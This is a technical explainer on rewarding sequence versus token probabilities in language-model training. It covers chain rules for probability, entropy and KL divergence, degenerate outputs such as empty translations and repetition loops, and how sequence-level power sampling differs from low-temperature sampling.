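# Rewarding probable sequences or probable tokens in language-model training, and when the output stops resembling human text

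## Sequence probability, token probability and human text

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict existing text, which produces the base model. Most models then go through further training, in which a signal raises the probability of certain outputs at the expense of others. Several such signals use the model's own probabilities. Some favour whole responses that already have a high probability under the model, and others push it towards confidence at each step of writing. Researchers use the term sharpening for moving a model's probability towards outputs that are already likely under it. Scoring whole responses and scoring single steps are equivalent for some quantities, but for others they promote different text. Either can push a model into writing text that hardly any person would produce.

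### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. At each step the model takes the prefix, which is the prompt and all tokens generated so far, and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

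The probability of the whole response, its sequence probability, follows from the chain rule. For a prompt x and a response of three tokens,

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂).

The probability of a response of any length is exactly the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the prompt asks about yesterday's weather and the response consists of "It", "rained" and a full stop. If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the sequence probability is 0.1. Products of many small numbers are awkward to work with, so people usually use surprisal, which is minus the natural logarithm of a probability, measured in nats. The three tokens have surprisals of 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 nats, which add up to 2.30 nats, the surprisal of the whole response.

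Every extra token can only lower the product. *Language Models*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example that any model assigns a vastly smaller probability to *War and Peace* than to *The Little Prince*. The usual remedy is to divide total surprisal by the number of tokens, which gives 0.77 nats per token for the weather report. A training signal that rewards sequence probability without this correction favours short responses.

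The network supplies only next-token probabilities. The blog post *What does a language model model?* points out that the sampling procedure defines the distribution over whole sequences, so a different procedure gives a different distribution. For example, lowering the temperature raises each next-token probability to a power above one and rescales the results, which changes the sequence probabilities without changing the network. Anyone quoting a sequence probability therefore has to name the sampling rule as well.

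### Entropy, one token at a time and over whole responses

Entropy is the average surprisal of a distribution, and it is low when the model puts most of the probability on one token. With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 nats if they are equally likely and 0.33 nats if their probabilities are 90% and 10%.

Entropy also has a chain rule, which *LongSSM* (2024), a paper on language models and long inputs, states for two variables as H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y | X). The entropy of the pair is the entropy of the first variable plus the average entropy of the second once the first is known. Applying this rule to each token in a response shows that sequence entropy equals the expected sum of the next-token entropies, where the expectation is over prefixes generated by the model itself.

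Suppose a model writes two tokens. The first is "Yes" with probability 0.6 or "No" with probability 0.4. After "Yes", the second token has two equally likely options, and after "No", it has two options with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of the first token is 0.67 nats. The entropy of the second is 0.69 nats after "Yes" and 0.33 after "No", which averages to 0.55 when weighted by the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The total is 1.22 nats, the same as the entropy computed directly from the four possible responses, which have probabilities 0.30, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.04.

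Swapping the first two probabilities, so that "No" comes first 60% of the time, leaves every next-token distribution as spread out as before. But sequence entropy falls to 1.15 nats, because the model now more often takes the branch with the predictable ending. A signal that lowers the entropy of each next-token distribution, with the prefixes held fixed, doesn't account for this change in how often the model takes each branch, while a signal on the entropy of the whole response does. The two signals can therefore push the model's parameters in different directions, even though the entropies they measure have the same total.

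### Forward and reverse KL

Training often means bringing one distribution close to another, and the standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on the order in which one names them. With a fixed target p and a trained model q,

forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

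reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln( q(y) / p(y) ).

The names "forward KL" and "reverse KL" depend on which distribution is optimised and which is fixed. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) uses them for the case where one optimises q and holds p fixed. In practice, the two divergences differ in which errors they penalise most heavily. According to *E²-OPSD* (2026), a paper on training a model against its own better-informed predictions, forward KL grows without limit when the target produces something to which the model gives almost no probability, while reverse KL does so when the model produces something that the target almost never does.

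The two measures can rank the same models in opposite order. For example, suppose the target gives two good answers, A and B, a probability of 0.495 each, and a bad answer, C, a probability of 0.01. One candidate model spreads its probability evenly, and the other puts nearly all of it on A.

| Candidate model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
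| Concentrated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out model, which gives the bad answer a third of the time but also gives both good ones. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated model, which almost never gives answer B and rarely gives a bad answer. A model flexible enough to copy the target exactly would score zero on both, so the choice of direction matters most when the model can't match the target.

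The chain rule also applies to KL divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) writes the KL from a model to a reference, over whole responses, as the expected sum of the KLs between their next-token distributions. The expectation is over responses sampled from the model, because the model comes first in the formula. In forward KL the target comes first, so the prefixes come from the target. Token-level KLs therefore add up to the sequence-level KL, in expectation, only if the prefixes are sampled from the distribution that comes first.

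Nobody can compute the sequence-level KL divergence between two neural language models exactly, because the sum runs over infinitely many strings. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) describe the usual workaround, which is to sample some responses and average the log-ratio of their two probabilities. That estimate is right on average but very noisy, and it can even be negative. They improve it by keeping the sampled prefixes and, at each one, replacing the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL between the two next-token distributions. The new estimate is still right on average, and its variance is never larger. Token-level quantities have an advantage here because the model outputs its whole next-token distribution at each prefix, whereas a sampled response is one draw from an enormous set.

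### Learning from the model's own samples

A base model learns from prefixes that people wrote. On-policy training uses responses sampled from the model being trained, so the prefixes include its own mistakes and habits. In practice, the samples often come from a slightly older version of the model. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that training commonly takes one to four update steps per batch of samples before the reference point for those samples moves.

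The basic on-policy method is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). The aim is to maximise the expected reward, Σ π(y | x) R(y), where π is the model and R(y) scores a response. Differentiating this sum gives the gradient of π(y | x) times R(y), added up over all responses, which looks hopeless to compute. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting that turns the sum back into an average over responses from the model:

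gradient of expected reward = average over sampled y of R(y) × gradient of ln π(y | x).

The update samples a response y and raises its log-probability in proportion to its reward, R(y). By the chain rule, ln π(y | x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, so every token is weighted by the same R(y). If a correct answer contains one foolish sentence, the update makes that sentence more likely as well. Only averaging over many samples separates the useful tokens from the others in the same responses.

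Lambert attributes the noise in these updates to the small number of responses used for each estimate, and notes that sparse rewards make it worse. Subtracting a baseline from each reward reduces this noise. For example, if a model writes four responses to a prompt and only the first is correct, subtracting the average reward of the other three from each response's reward gives the correct response a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of −1/3. The expected gradient does not change, because the baseline for each response does not depend on that response.

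Rewards can also be assigned to individual tokens. In Lambert's general form, each token is weighted by the sum of the rewards from that step onward, with later rewards multiplied by γ for each step of delay. Language-model work normally sets γ to 1, so an early token's weight includes all later rewards in full. With γ at 0, a token's weight is only its own immediate reward. For choosing a signal, this is the most important distinction. A sequence-level signal scores the whole response and credits each token with what follows it, while a token-level signal scores each next-token choice, or the whole next-token distribution, given its prefix.

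### What it means to leave human text

In mathematics the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. Taken literally, that definition is useless for a language model. The network computes a score z for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

P(v | prefix) = exp(zᵥ) / Σ exp(zᵤ), with the sum over the whole vocabulary,

and an exponential is never zero. As Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, observe, every finite response that the generation rules permit therefore has some positive probability, although many lie so deep in the tail that finite sampling will never reveal them. Strictly speaking, no amount of training moves such a model outside its support. (A sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens does create real zeros, but those belong to the sampler.)

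The workable definition of support uses a threshold. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning, counts a response as part of a model's empirical support only if its probability exceeds a small value ε. Wu and colleagues apply the threshold to the probability of getting any correct answer to a question, and tie it to the number of samples one can draw. An event with probability s occurs at least once in n samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in ten thousand, a thousand samples will include the event less than 10% of the time.

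Human text support can be defined similarly, as the set of texts that people write with non-negligible probability, which in practice means above a threshold the investigator chooses. The threshold must allow for length. An ordinary 500-token response, at 2 nats per token, has a probability of about one in 10⁴³⁴, so a single cut-off for all lengths would exclude every long document. Bounding the average surprisal per token, or the surprisal of each token given its prefix, avoids this problem.

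The human distribution cannot be observed directly, and may not even be well defined. Aboulalaâ takes it to be the distribution of a passage drawn at random from everything written in the language, and notes that an ungrammatical sentence has a small but nonzero probability under it. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, concede that the meaning of a "true" distribution of language is unclear, and use the one behind internet text instead. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, treat it as unknown but fixed, though it may depend on the task, so people doing mathematics can have their own distribution. They measure drift as the forward KL from human language to the model, and assume that both give every text some probability. By this measure, a model drifts further as it gives less probability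 to what people write, and drift has no upper limit. Departure from human text is then a matter of degree, as it is with a threshold.

Investigators can query a base model, but it is only a proxy for the distribution of human text. Its first error is to give implausible tokens too much probability. Its training minimises forward KL to a sample of text, so the loss on a token that occurs in the data goes to infinity as the model's probability for it goes to zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) argues that the model therefore learns to spread a little probability over everything, and describes it as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. To show the effect, the paper samples from a much simpler model, which predicts each word from the previous four, after mixing in a uniform distribution. The text stayed coherent until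 the sampler drew a word outside the original model's support, then became nonsense because the model had never seen any of the prefixes that followed. Aboulalaâ calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token sample is almost certain to include one. Plain sampling from a base model can therefore produce text that doesn't resemble human text, even before anyone adds a training signal.

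A base model can also assign very low surprisal per token to text that people seldom write, such as a repetition loop, in which each repeat of a phrase makes the next more probable. Conversely, human text in a style that the training data hardly covered may look improbable. Both high and very low surprisal are therefore reasons to doubt that text resembles human writing, and typical text, whose surprisal is near the average for its source, is the safer reference. Resembling human text is also different from being true, since a common misconception is well within the support of human text and a correct proof in private shorthand may be outside it.

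Anyone who adds a training signal to a language model must decide whether to score whole responses or individual next-token choices. This decision determines which outputs become more probable and how noisy the signal is. They also need a way to detect when outputs no longer resemble human text, even though the only tool available is another model. Even a KL penalty, which discourages the trained model from moving away from a reference model, anchors it to the reference model's distribution rather than to human text.

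## Before adding a signal: where a text-trained model's probable outputs lie

A signal that favours probable outputs can only reinforce what the model already makes probable. In models trained on human text alone, the most probable outputs are poor examples of human text. Researchers who searched for them found blank translations and endlessly repeated phrases. Training on tokens instead of whole texts doesn't explain this, because the choice of unit makes no difference when the training data is human text.

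### One loss on human text

During ordinary training the model reads a document that someone wrote, and the loss at each position is the surprisal of the token that follows. By the chain rule, these losses add up to the surprisal of the whole document, so the sum of the token losses and the sequence loss are the same quantity, with the same gradient. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023), which presents a training method that lets a model delete its last token, derives the same result for human text as a whole. It shows that the forward KL over whole sequences equals the expected sum of the token losses minus the entropy of human text, which does not depend on the model.

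The equality no longer holds if a developer takes the common shortcut of averaging the loss within each document before combining documents. A token in a 10-token document then counts a hundred times as much as a token in a 1,000-token document. Cundy and Ermon warn that this makes the estimate inconsistent, meaning it doesn't converge on the true value even with unlimited data.

The equality also requires that the prefixes stay fixed, as they do when people wrote them. Whether a signal scores tokens or whole responses matters only once the model writes its own prefixes.

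### How small errors compound

Training never removes all error. Suppose that at each step a model has a 0.001 probability of choosing a token that makes the text unlike anything a person would write, and that the text then stays that way. The chance that a 1,000-token output stays human-like is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 100 tokens it is 90%, and for 10,000 tokens it is less than one in 20,000.

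Such an error barely raises the training loss. In a simple chain of the kind Cundy and Ermon describe, an error rate of ε per step adds about nε nats to the forward KL over n steps. Here that comes to 1 nat for the 1,000-token text, or 0.001 nats per token, while the loss on ordinary text is already 2 nats or more per token. The loss is also computed only on human-written prefixes, so it doesn't train the model to recover after a mistake.

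Imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying an expert, has a standard bound for this problem. Suppose the learner errs with probability at most ε at each step, as long as it is in situations that the expert would also reach. Over T steps, its first error falls on step t with probability at most ε, and it then spoils at most the T − t + 1 steps that remain. Adding these up over all t gives

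expected number of spoiled steps ≤ εT(T + 1)/2.

The bound grows with the square of the output's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the bound. For the example above, the bound is about 500 tokens out of 1,000, and the exact expectation is 368. If the model could instead recover, with each departure lasting ten tokens before the text returned to normal, only about 10 tokens in 1,000 would be affected, and the number would grow in proportion to length.

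Exposure bias is the mismatch between the human-written prefixes a model sees in training and the prefixes it generates itself in use. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) measured how much this mismatch harms quality, diversity and consistency, and checked the results with human raters. The harm was limited and, contrary to the compounding argument, did not grow as the prefix got longer. The paper attributes this to the models' ability to recover from distorted prefixes, which is plausible for a model trained on web pages, since they are full of typos and abrupt changes of subject. Still, the quadratic bound describes a worst case, and an average over many outputs can hide the few that never recover, of which repetition loops are the clearest example.

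### Why the most probable sequence is not typical

The most probable output of even a perfect model of human text would be odd. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) explains this with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times ((0.6/0.4)⁴⁰) as probable as any one sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But its probability is only about 7 in 10²³, so in practice it never comes up. About 10²⁸ different sequences have exactly 60 heads, and together they come up 8% of the time. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads come up about 97% of the time.

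The coin's entropy is 0.67 nats per flip, while the run of heads has a surprisal of only 0.51 nats per flip. In information theory, the typical set is the set of all sequences of a given length whose surprisal per symbol is within a small margin of the source's entropy per symbol. As the length grows, the set's total probability approaches 1, although the most probable sequence often lies outside it. By analogy, typical text is text whose surprisal per symbol is close to the language's entropy per symbol.

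The analogy is loose because the theorem assumes a source that never stops and whose long-run statistics can be estimated from one long sample, whereas a language model stops at its end token. Meister and colleagues therefore define a stricter, local version of typicality, in which each token's surprisal must be close to the entropy of the next-token distribution at that point. They compared the two on human text for three generation tasks, and the differences clustered around zero.

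Scoring single tokens has the same problem as scoring whole sequences. Rewarding the most probable sequence of flips leads to 100 heads, and so does rewarding the more likely face on each flip.

### Empty translations

The first precise measurements of how bad the most probable output can be came from machine translation. Translation systems normally use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs at each step and extends them, so it can miss the most probable complete output. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built a search that always finds it. Each added token lowers the probability of the sequence, so once the search has one complete translation, it can discard every partial translation that is already less probable. They ran it with an English-to-German model on a test set of 2,169 sentences.

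For 51.8% of the sentences, including almost all of those above 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty, consisting only of the end token. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with a beam of ten to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search produced good translations partly because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. With a larger and better model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

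Exact search failed mostly because its translations were the wrong length. On a subset of the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted it to translations as long as the human one, and it scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. Dividing log-probability by length instead gave 36.4. They take the 36.4 as a sign that length normalisation doesn't fix the model's underlying fault. But the three scores are close, so among translations of about the right length, the most probable one was probably good.

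A small error is enough to make the empty translation the most probable output. Suppose a good 30-token translation has a surprisal of 0.5 nats per token, or 15 nats in total. Its probability is about 3 in 10 million. If the model also gives a probability of one in a thousand to stopping immediately, the empty output is over 3,000 times as probable as the good translation. Yet 999 in 1,000 samples will contain some text, because many good translations share the rest of the probability. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), which extended exact search to the ten most probable outputs, reports an example in which the empty output came first and the best translation tenth.

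Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, tested whether such results discredit the model or only the search for its most probable output (its mode). They drew 1,000 plain samples per test sentence from models translating between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, in both directions. Depending on the language pair, between 2.8% and 33.3% of the sentences received at least one empty translation, and those sentences averaged 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 samples. The samples also matched human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order, while beam search usually produced text that was too short. For one group of test sentences, in Nepali and Sinhala, the 1,000 samples together covered less than 1% of the model's probability. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode is "essentially arbitrary". *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), a thesis on using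 pretrained models, accepts that one should judge the whole distribution, but examines what causes bad modes and whether searching for probable outputs can still be useful.

On a 0–100 scale of similarity to the human translation, single samples of English-to-German news scored 20.5, and beam search scored 34.9. In translation, moving some way towards probable outputs helped a great deal, and only going all the way to the most probable output did severe damage. Eikema and Aziz also tried choosing, out of 30 samples, the one most similar to the others on average. This rule easily rejects an empty output, which resembles none of the others. It beat beam search for the languages with little training data (26.0 against 24.3) and lost to it for German (34.4 against 37.1).

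### Repetition loops

The most probable outputs fail differently for stories and web pages, which can continue in many ways, than for translations, which must follow a source. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, the openings of web pages it hadn't seen in training. They generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. The surprisal figures below are the logarithms of the perplexities they report. A text counts as a loop if it ends with a phrase repeated at least three times.

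| Source of text | Surprisal per token (nats) | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.52 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token at each step | 0.41 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 0.39 | 28.94% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 2.33 | 0.66% |
| Plain sampling | 3.12 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 2.57 | 0.36% |

Beam search and always choosing the most probable token both produced text with about a sixth of the surprisal of human writing. Wider beams produced loops less often, but their outputs were also shorter, so the lower rate isn't evidence of better text. With a beam of 64 or more, the model tended to stop immediately, much like the translation systems.

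Plain sampling erred in the other direction, producing text whose average surprisal was 0.6 nats per token higher than that of human text. If the model matched human text exactly, the two averages would be equal. Holtzman and colleagues argue that once unlikely tokens are in the context, the model has trouble returning to ordinary text. This counts against the reassuring results on self-recovery, at least for open-ended writing. Their method, nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p, and it came closest to the human figure.

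They conjecture that human text avoids the most probable wording because people don't bother to state the obvious, and they doubt that larger models trained on the same loss would fix the problem. The coin example shows that part of the effect can be explained without a theory of conversation, but it doesn't explain why the most probable text should be a loop.

Loops come from a feedback effect. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase makes another repetition more probable, for nearly every phrase they tried, including phrases drawn at random. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the prompt of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. They also tested models with 125 million to 65 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences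 from each of three sources. After ten repeats, the probability of the repeated sentence had risen sharply in every model, even for strings of random words.

To find the smallest unit of the effect, Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a sentence constant and replaced the rest at random each time the sentence repeated. When the two tokens were adjacent, a few repeats raised the probability of the second token after the first from near 0 to about 0.4. With other tokens in between, it rose to about 0.2, whatever the distance. The effect was stronger in larger models. It seems to come from a pattern in human text. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. Learning this pattern helps a model predict human text, and the same effect helps it follow examples in a prompt by copying their format. Training that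 removed the effect altogether would therefore make the model worse at both.

The model applies the regularity far beyond the point where it holds in human writing. A writer who has used a phrase five times in a row normally stops, but a model caught in a loop becomes less likely to stop with each repetition. If each token of a loop has probability 0.999, the loop has a 61% chance of continuing for at least 500 more tokens.

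The usual remedy for short outputs is to reward low average surprisal per token instead of low total surprisal, but this favors long loops. Suppose a 100-token text averages 2.5 nats per token. Adding 900 tokens of loop at 0.001 nats each raises the total only from 250 to about 251 nats, while the average falls from 2.5 to about 0.25. The outputs still need to be checked with either reward.

### Where human ratings peak

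Loops and blanks are extreme cases. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) asked whether quality also depends on surprisal in ordinary outputs. They hypothesized that text seems human-like when its total surprisal is close to the average for the source, and unnatural when it is much higher or lower. They tested this on stories from a version of GPT-2 and news summaries from BART, using several generation methods. Five raters scored each text from 0 to 7, with 200 texts per method and task. The model's entropy for each prompt was estimated from 100 samples.

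The human-written texts and the best-rated model texts had surprisal close to the entropy, while the worst-rated model texts had much lower surprisal. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received significantly higher ratings than texts outside it, and the pattern held when Meister and colleagues divided surprisal by length. This is good evidence that text can be too probable. The evidence about text that is too improbable is weak, because most of the generation methods tend to produce probable text and fewer than 5% of the rated texts lay on the high-surprisal side.

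Turning typicality into better text is harder. *Locally Typical Sampling* presents a method that samples only from the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the entropy of the next-token distribution, adding tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. In story writing with GPT-2 Large, the method's output received mean ratings of 4.13 or 4.15, depending on the setting. Nucleus sampling received 4.09 or 4.13, plain sampling 4.13 and the human stories 4.12, all with a standard error of about 0.02. The method reduced repetition compared with nucleus and top-k sampling (top-k draws from a fixed number of the most probable tokens), but raters barely distinguished between these sources. Unusually low average surprisal can help identify problems in a text, but within the normal range, a text's distance from the average is a poor guide to its quality.

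### Probability and quality after preference tuning

Most models in use have gone through preference tuning. A reward model learns from human comparisons to score responses, and the language model then trains to raise that score r while a KL penalty, weighted by β, holds it near its earlier state p. The ideal result of this training is

p₊(y) = p(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, take logarithms, which gives

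ln p₊(y) = ln p(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z.

In a large collection of samples from p₊, the average of the left side is almost certain to be close to a constant, the negative of p₊'s entropy, for the same reason that long runs of coin flips have nearly the same surprisal per flip. The average log-probability under the earlier model and the average reward divided by β must then add up to roughly a constant, so a collection with a higher average on one will have a lower average on the other.

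They tested this on a preference-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, with two responses to each of 1,000 prompts under 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. Among single responses, those more probable under the earlier model tended to get higher rewards, with a rank correlation of +0.38. Across resampled collections of responses, however, average log-probability under the earlier model and average reward had a correlation of −0.93, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Samplers set to produce more probable responses got lower rewards on average, and higher temperatures gave less probable text and higher rewards.

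Both numbers use a reward model's score as the measure of quality, and that score can be wrong in ways that human raters would notice. The formula applies to plain samples from the tuned model, but most of the collections came from altered samplers, so the −0.93 also reflects the effects of those samplers. The +0.38 pools responses to many prompts. Easy prompts may have responses that are both probable and good, which would produce a positive correlation even if the more probable response to any given prompt is no better.

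None of the measurements in this section comes from a 2025 or 2026 model. The chain rule and the coin arithmetic hold for any model, but more recent training may have made looping, early stopping and recovery from mistakes more or less common.

### The check to make first

Before rewarding probability, a developer should check whether more probable responses tend to be better on the task. A direct way is to sample 32 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, using the same sampling rule as training, and score them by a standard independent of the model's probabilities, such as verified answers or human ratings. The developer then compares the score of each prompt's most probable response with the average score of all 32. Comparing within prompts avoids the pooling problem in the Llama 2 result, and picking the most probable response imitates what training would do.

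For example, if the average response is correct 40% of the time and the most probable one 55% of the time, a signal that favours probable responses could improve accuracy. With 300 prompts, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 6 points. Ranking the responses by both total log-probability and average log-probability per token is useful, because the total favours short answers and the average favours loops. If the two rankings disagree, length probably has a large effect on which responses rank highest.

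Training will push the model towards very probable outputs, which ordinary samples rarely include. The developer should therefore add some responses generated at low temperature, and some that take the most probable token at every step, then plot quality against surprisal per token. In translation, quality rose over much of the range as outputs became more probable, then collapsed. If the plot shows a similar turn, that is roughly how far training can go before it does harm. If quality stays flat or falls from the start as responses become more probable, rewarding probability will make them more alike without making them better. This happens on some of the tasks where people have tried confidence rewards.

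## Choosing what to sharpen: whole sequences or each next token

If more probable responses tend to be better on a task, a developer still has to choose whether to sharpen the distribution over whole responses or over each next token. A program can do either while the model generates text, without training it, so comparing the two on the same unchanged model shows the effect of this choice alone.

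### Two ways to raise probabilities to a power

Sequence sharpening raises the probability of every whole response to a power α greater than 1, then divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

π(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α, with the sum over all responses y′.

The result is called the power distribution. With α = 2, a response that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. As α grows, the distribution concentrates on the single most probable response.

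Token sharpening does the same to each next-token distribution and normalises at every step:

q(v | prefix) = p(v | prefix)^α / Σ p(u | prefix)^α, with the sum over the vocabulary.

This is low-temperature sampling, with a temperature of 1/α, so α = 4 means a temperature of 0.25. As α grows, it approaches greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

The two are easy to confuse, and Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call their equivalence a common misconception. A model with two tokens, a and b, is enough to show the difference. Suppose it writes responses of exactly two tokens with the probabilities in the second column below. (The figures adapt an example by Karan and Du, whose own probabilities add up to only 0.90.)

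| Response | Model | Sequence sharpening, α = 2 | Token sharpening, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| aa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sequence sharpening squares 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28 to get 0.194, 0.078 and 0.078, and dividing by their total gives ab a probability of 55%. Token sharpening starts with the first token, which is a with probability 0.44 and b with probability 0.56. Squaring and normalising these gives a a probability of 38%. Sharpening the second token changes nothing, because b always follows a and the two options after b are equally likely, so ab also has a probability of 38%.

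Token sharpening lowers the probability of the most probable response, `ab`, from 44% to 38%, and raising α lowers it further. At α = 4, the first token is `a` 75% of the time with sequence sharpening and 28% of the time with token sharpening. Greedy decoding never produces `ab`. It picks `b` first, because 0.56 is more than 0.44, and ends with `ba` or `bb`, which each had an original probability of 0.28.

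### Why sequence sharpening looks ahead

The difference lies in the order of two operations. To find how much weight a next token v gets, one has to add up all the ways the text could continue after it. Sequence sharpening takes the power of each continuation first and then adds, while token sharpening adds first:

sequence sharpening: weight of v = Σ p(prefix, v, continuation)^α

token sharpening: weight of v = ( Σ p(prefix, v, continuation) )^α

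For b in the example, the sum of powers is 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, and the power of the sum is (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314. For a, which has only one continuation, both are 0.194.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, use the chain rule to separate the part of the weight that token sharpening leaves out:

weight of v under sequence sharpening ∝ p(v | prefix)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) = Σ p(continuation | prefix, v)^α.

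The first factor is token sharpening. The second, ζ, is 1 if only one continuation is possible and shrinks as the probability spreads over more continuations. With n equally likely continuations, it equals n^(1−α). In the example, ζ is 1 after a and 0.5 after b, which is enough to make a more likely than b. Nothing follows the last token of a response, so ζ is 1 and the two methods give the same probabilities.

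Sequence sharpening looks ahead by adjusting each choice for how predictable the rest of the response will be. Ji and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a model that has to add 2 and 2. With probability 0.4 it plans first, and then answers correctly 95% of the time. With probability 0.6 it guesses, and is right 55% of the time. Plain sampling is therefore right 71% of the time. At α = 4, token sharpening plans only 16.5% of the time and is right 74% of the time, while sequence sharpening plans 55% of the time and is right 86% of the time.

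But the correction depends only on how predictable the continuation is, so it favors a predictable wrong answer as much as a predictable right one. Suppose the plan led to the wrong answer 95% of the time, with everything else the same. Sequence sharpening would still produce the plan 55% of the time, but its answers would now be right only 31% of the time, compared with 58% for token sharpening.

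The correction can also be very large. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, proves that the two sharpened distributions can have almost no overlap even for texts of two tokens. In its construction, one possible first token is always followed by the same token, and the other is followed by one of many equally likely tokens. If the former has a probability of 25% and the latter has 75%, split evenly over 20 continuations, then at α = 4 sequence sharpening chooses the former 99% of the time and token sharpening chooses it about 1% of the time.

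In real text, those 20 continuations might be 20 wordings of the same correct argument. The power distribution weights each string separately, so it penalises an idea that people can phrase in many ways and favours one with a fixed wording. This probably matters less for mathematics, where much of the notation is standard, than for essays or advice.

An immediate stop is the extreme case because nothing follows the end token, so its ζ is 1. In the earlier translation example, the empty output had a probability of one in a thousand and each good translation about 3 in 10 million. At α = 4, the power distribution would produce the empty output almost every time. Token sharpening at the same α would fix this fault. If the most probable first word has a probability of at least 0.1, the model would stop immediately no more than about once in 100 million attempts.

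### How to sample from the power distribution

Token sharpening requires no extra computation, but sampling exactly from the power distribution is infeasible because the sum in its denominator runs over every possible response. But a program can compute p(y)^α for any given response, and the ratio of two such values doesn't involve the sum. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953, needs only these ratios. It starts from some response, proposes a change, accepts or rejects it at random, and repeats.

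Karan and Du's version builds the response in blocks of 192 tokens, up to a limit of 3,072. The program first writes a block at temperature 1/α. It then picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, keeps everything before it, and rewrites everything after it at the same temperature. It accepts the rewrite with probability A, or always if A is above 1, where

A = ( p(new text) / p(old text) )^α × q(old ending) / q(new ending),

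and q is the probability of proposing that ending from the shared prefix. After ten such attempts it adds the next block. Later attempts can still reach back and rewrite earlier blocks.

The factor with q corrects for the proposals favouring some endings over others. In the two-token example, a move from ba to ab has A = (0.44/0.28)² × (0.31/0.38), which is 2, so the program always accepts it. The reverse move has A = 0.5, so the program accepts it half the time. Repeating these moves raises the share of ab from 38%, its share under token sharpening, to 55%, its share under sequence sharpening.

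The numbers come out as exactly 2 and 0.5 because, when the proposals use temperature 1/α, everything in A cancels except the normalising sums, Σ p(u | prefix)^α, that token sharpening divides by at each step. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same quantity for a different sampler. Each sum is close to 1 where the model gives one token nearly all the probability, and small where many tokens are plausible. A is the product of these sums along the new ending, divided by their product along the old one. Sequence sharpening is therefore token sharpening plus extra weight on responses where the model's probability was concentrated on few tokens at each step.

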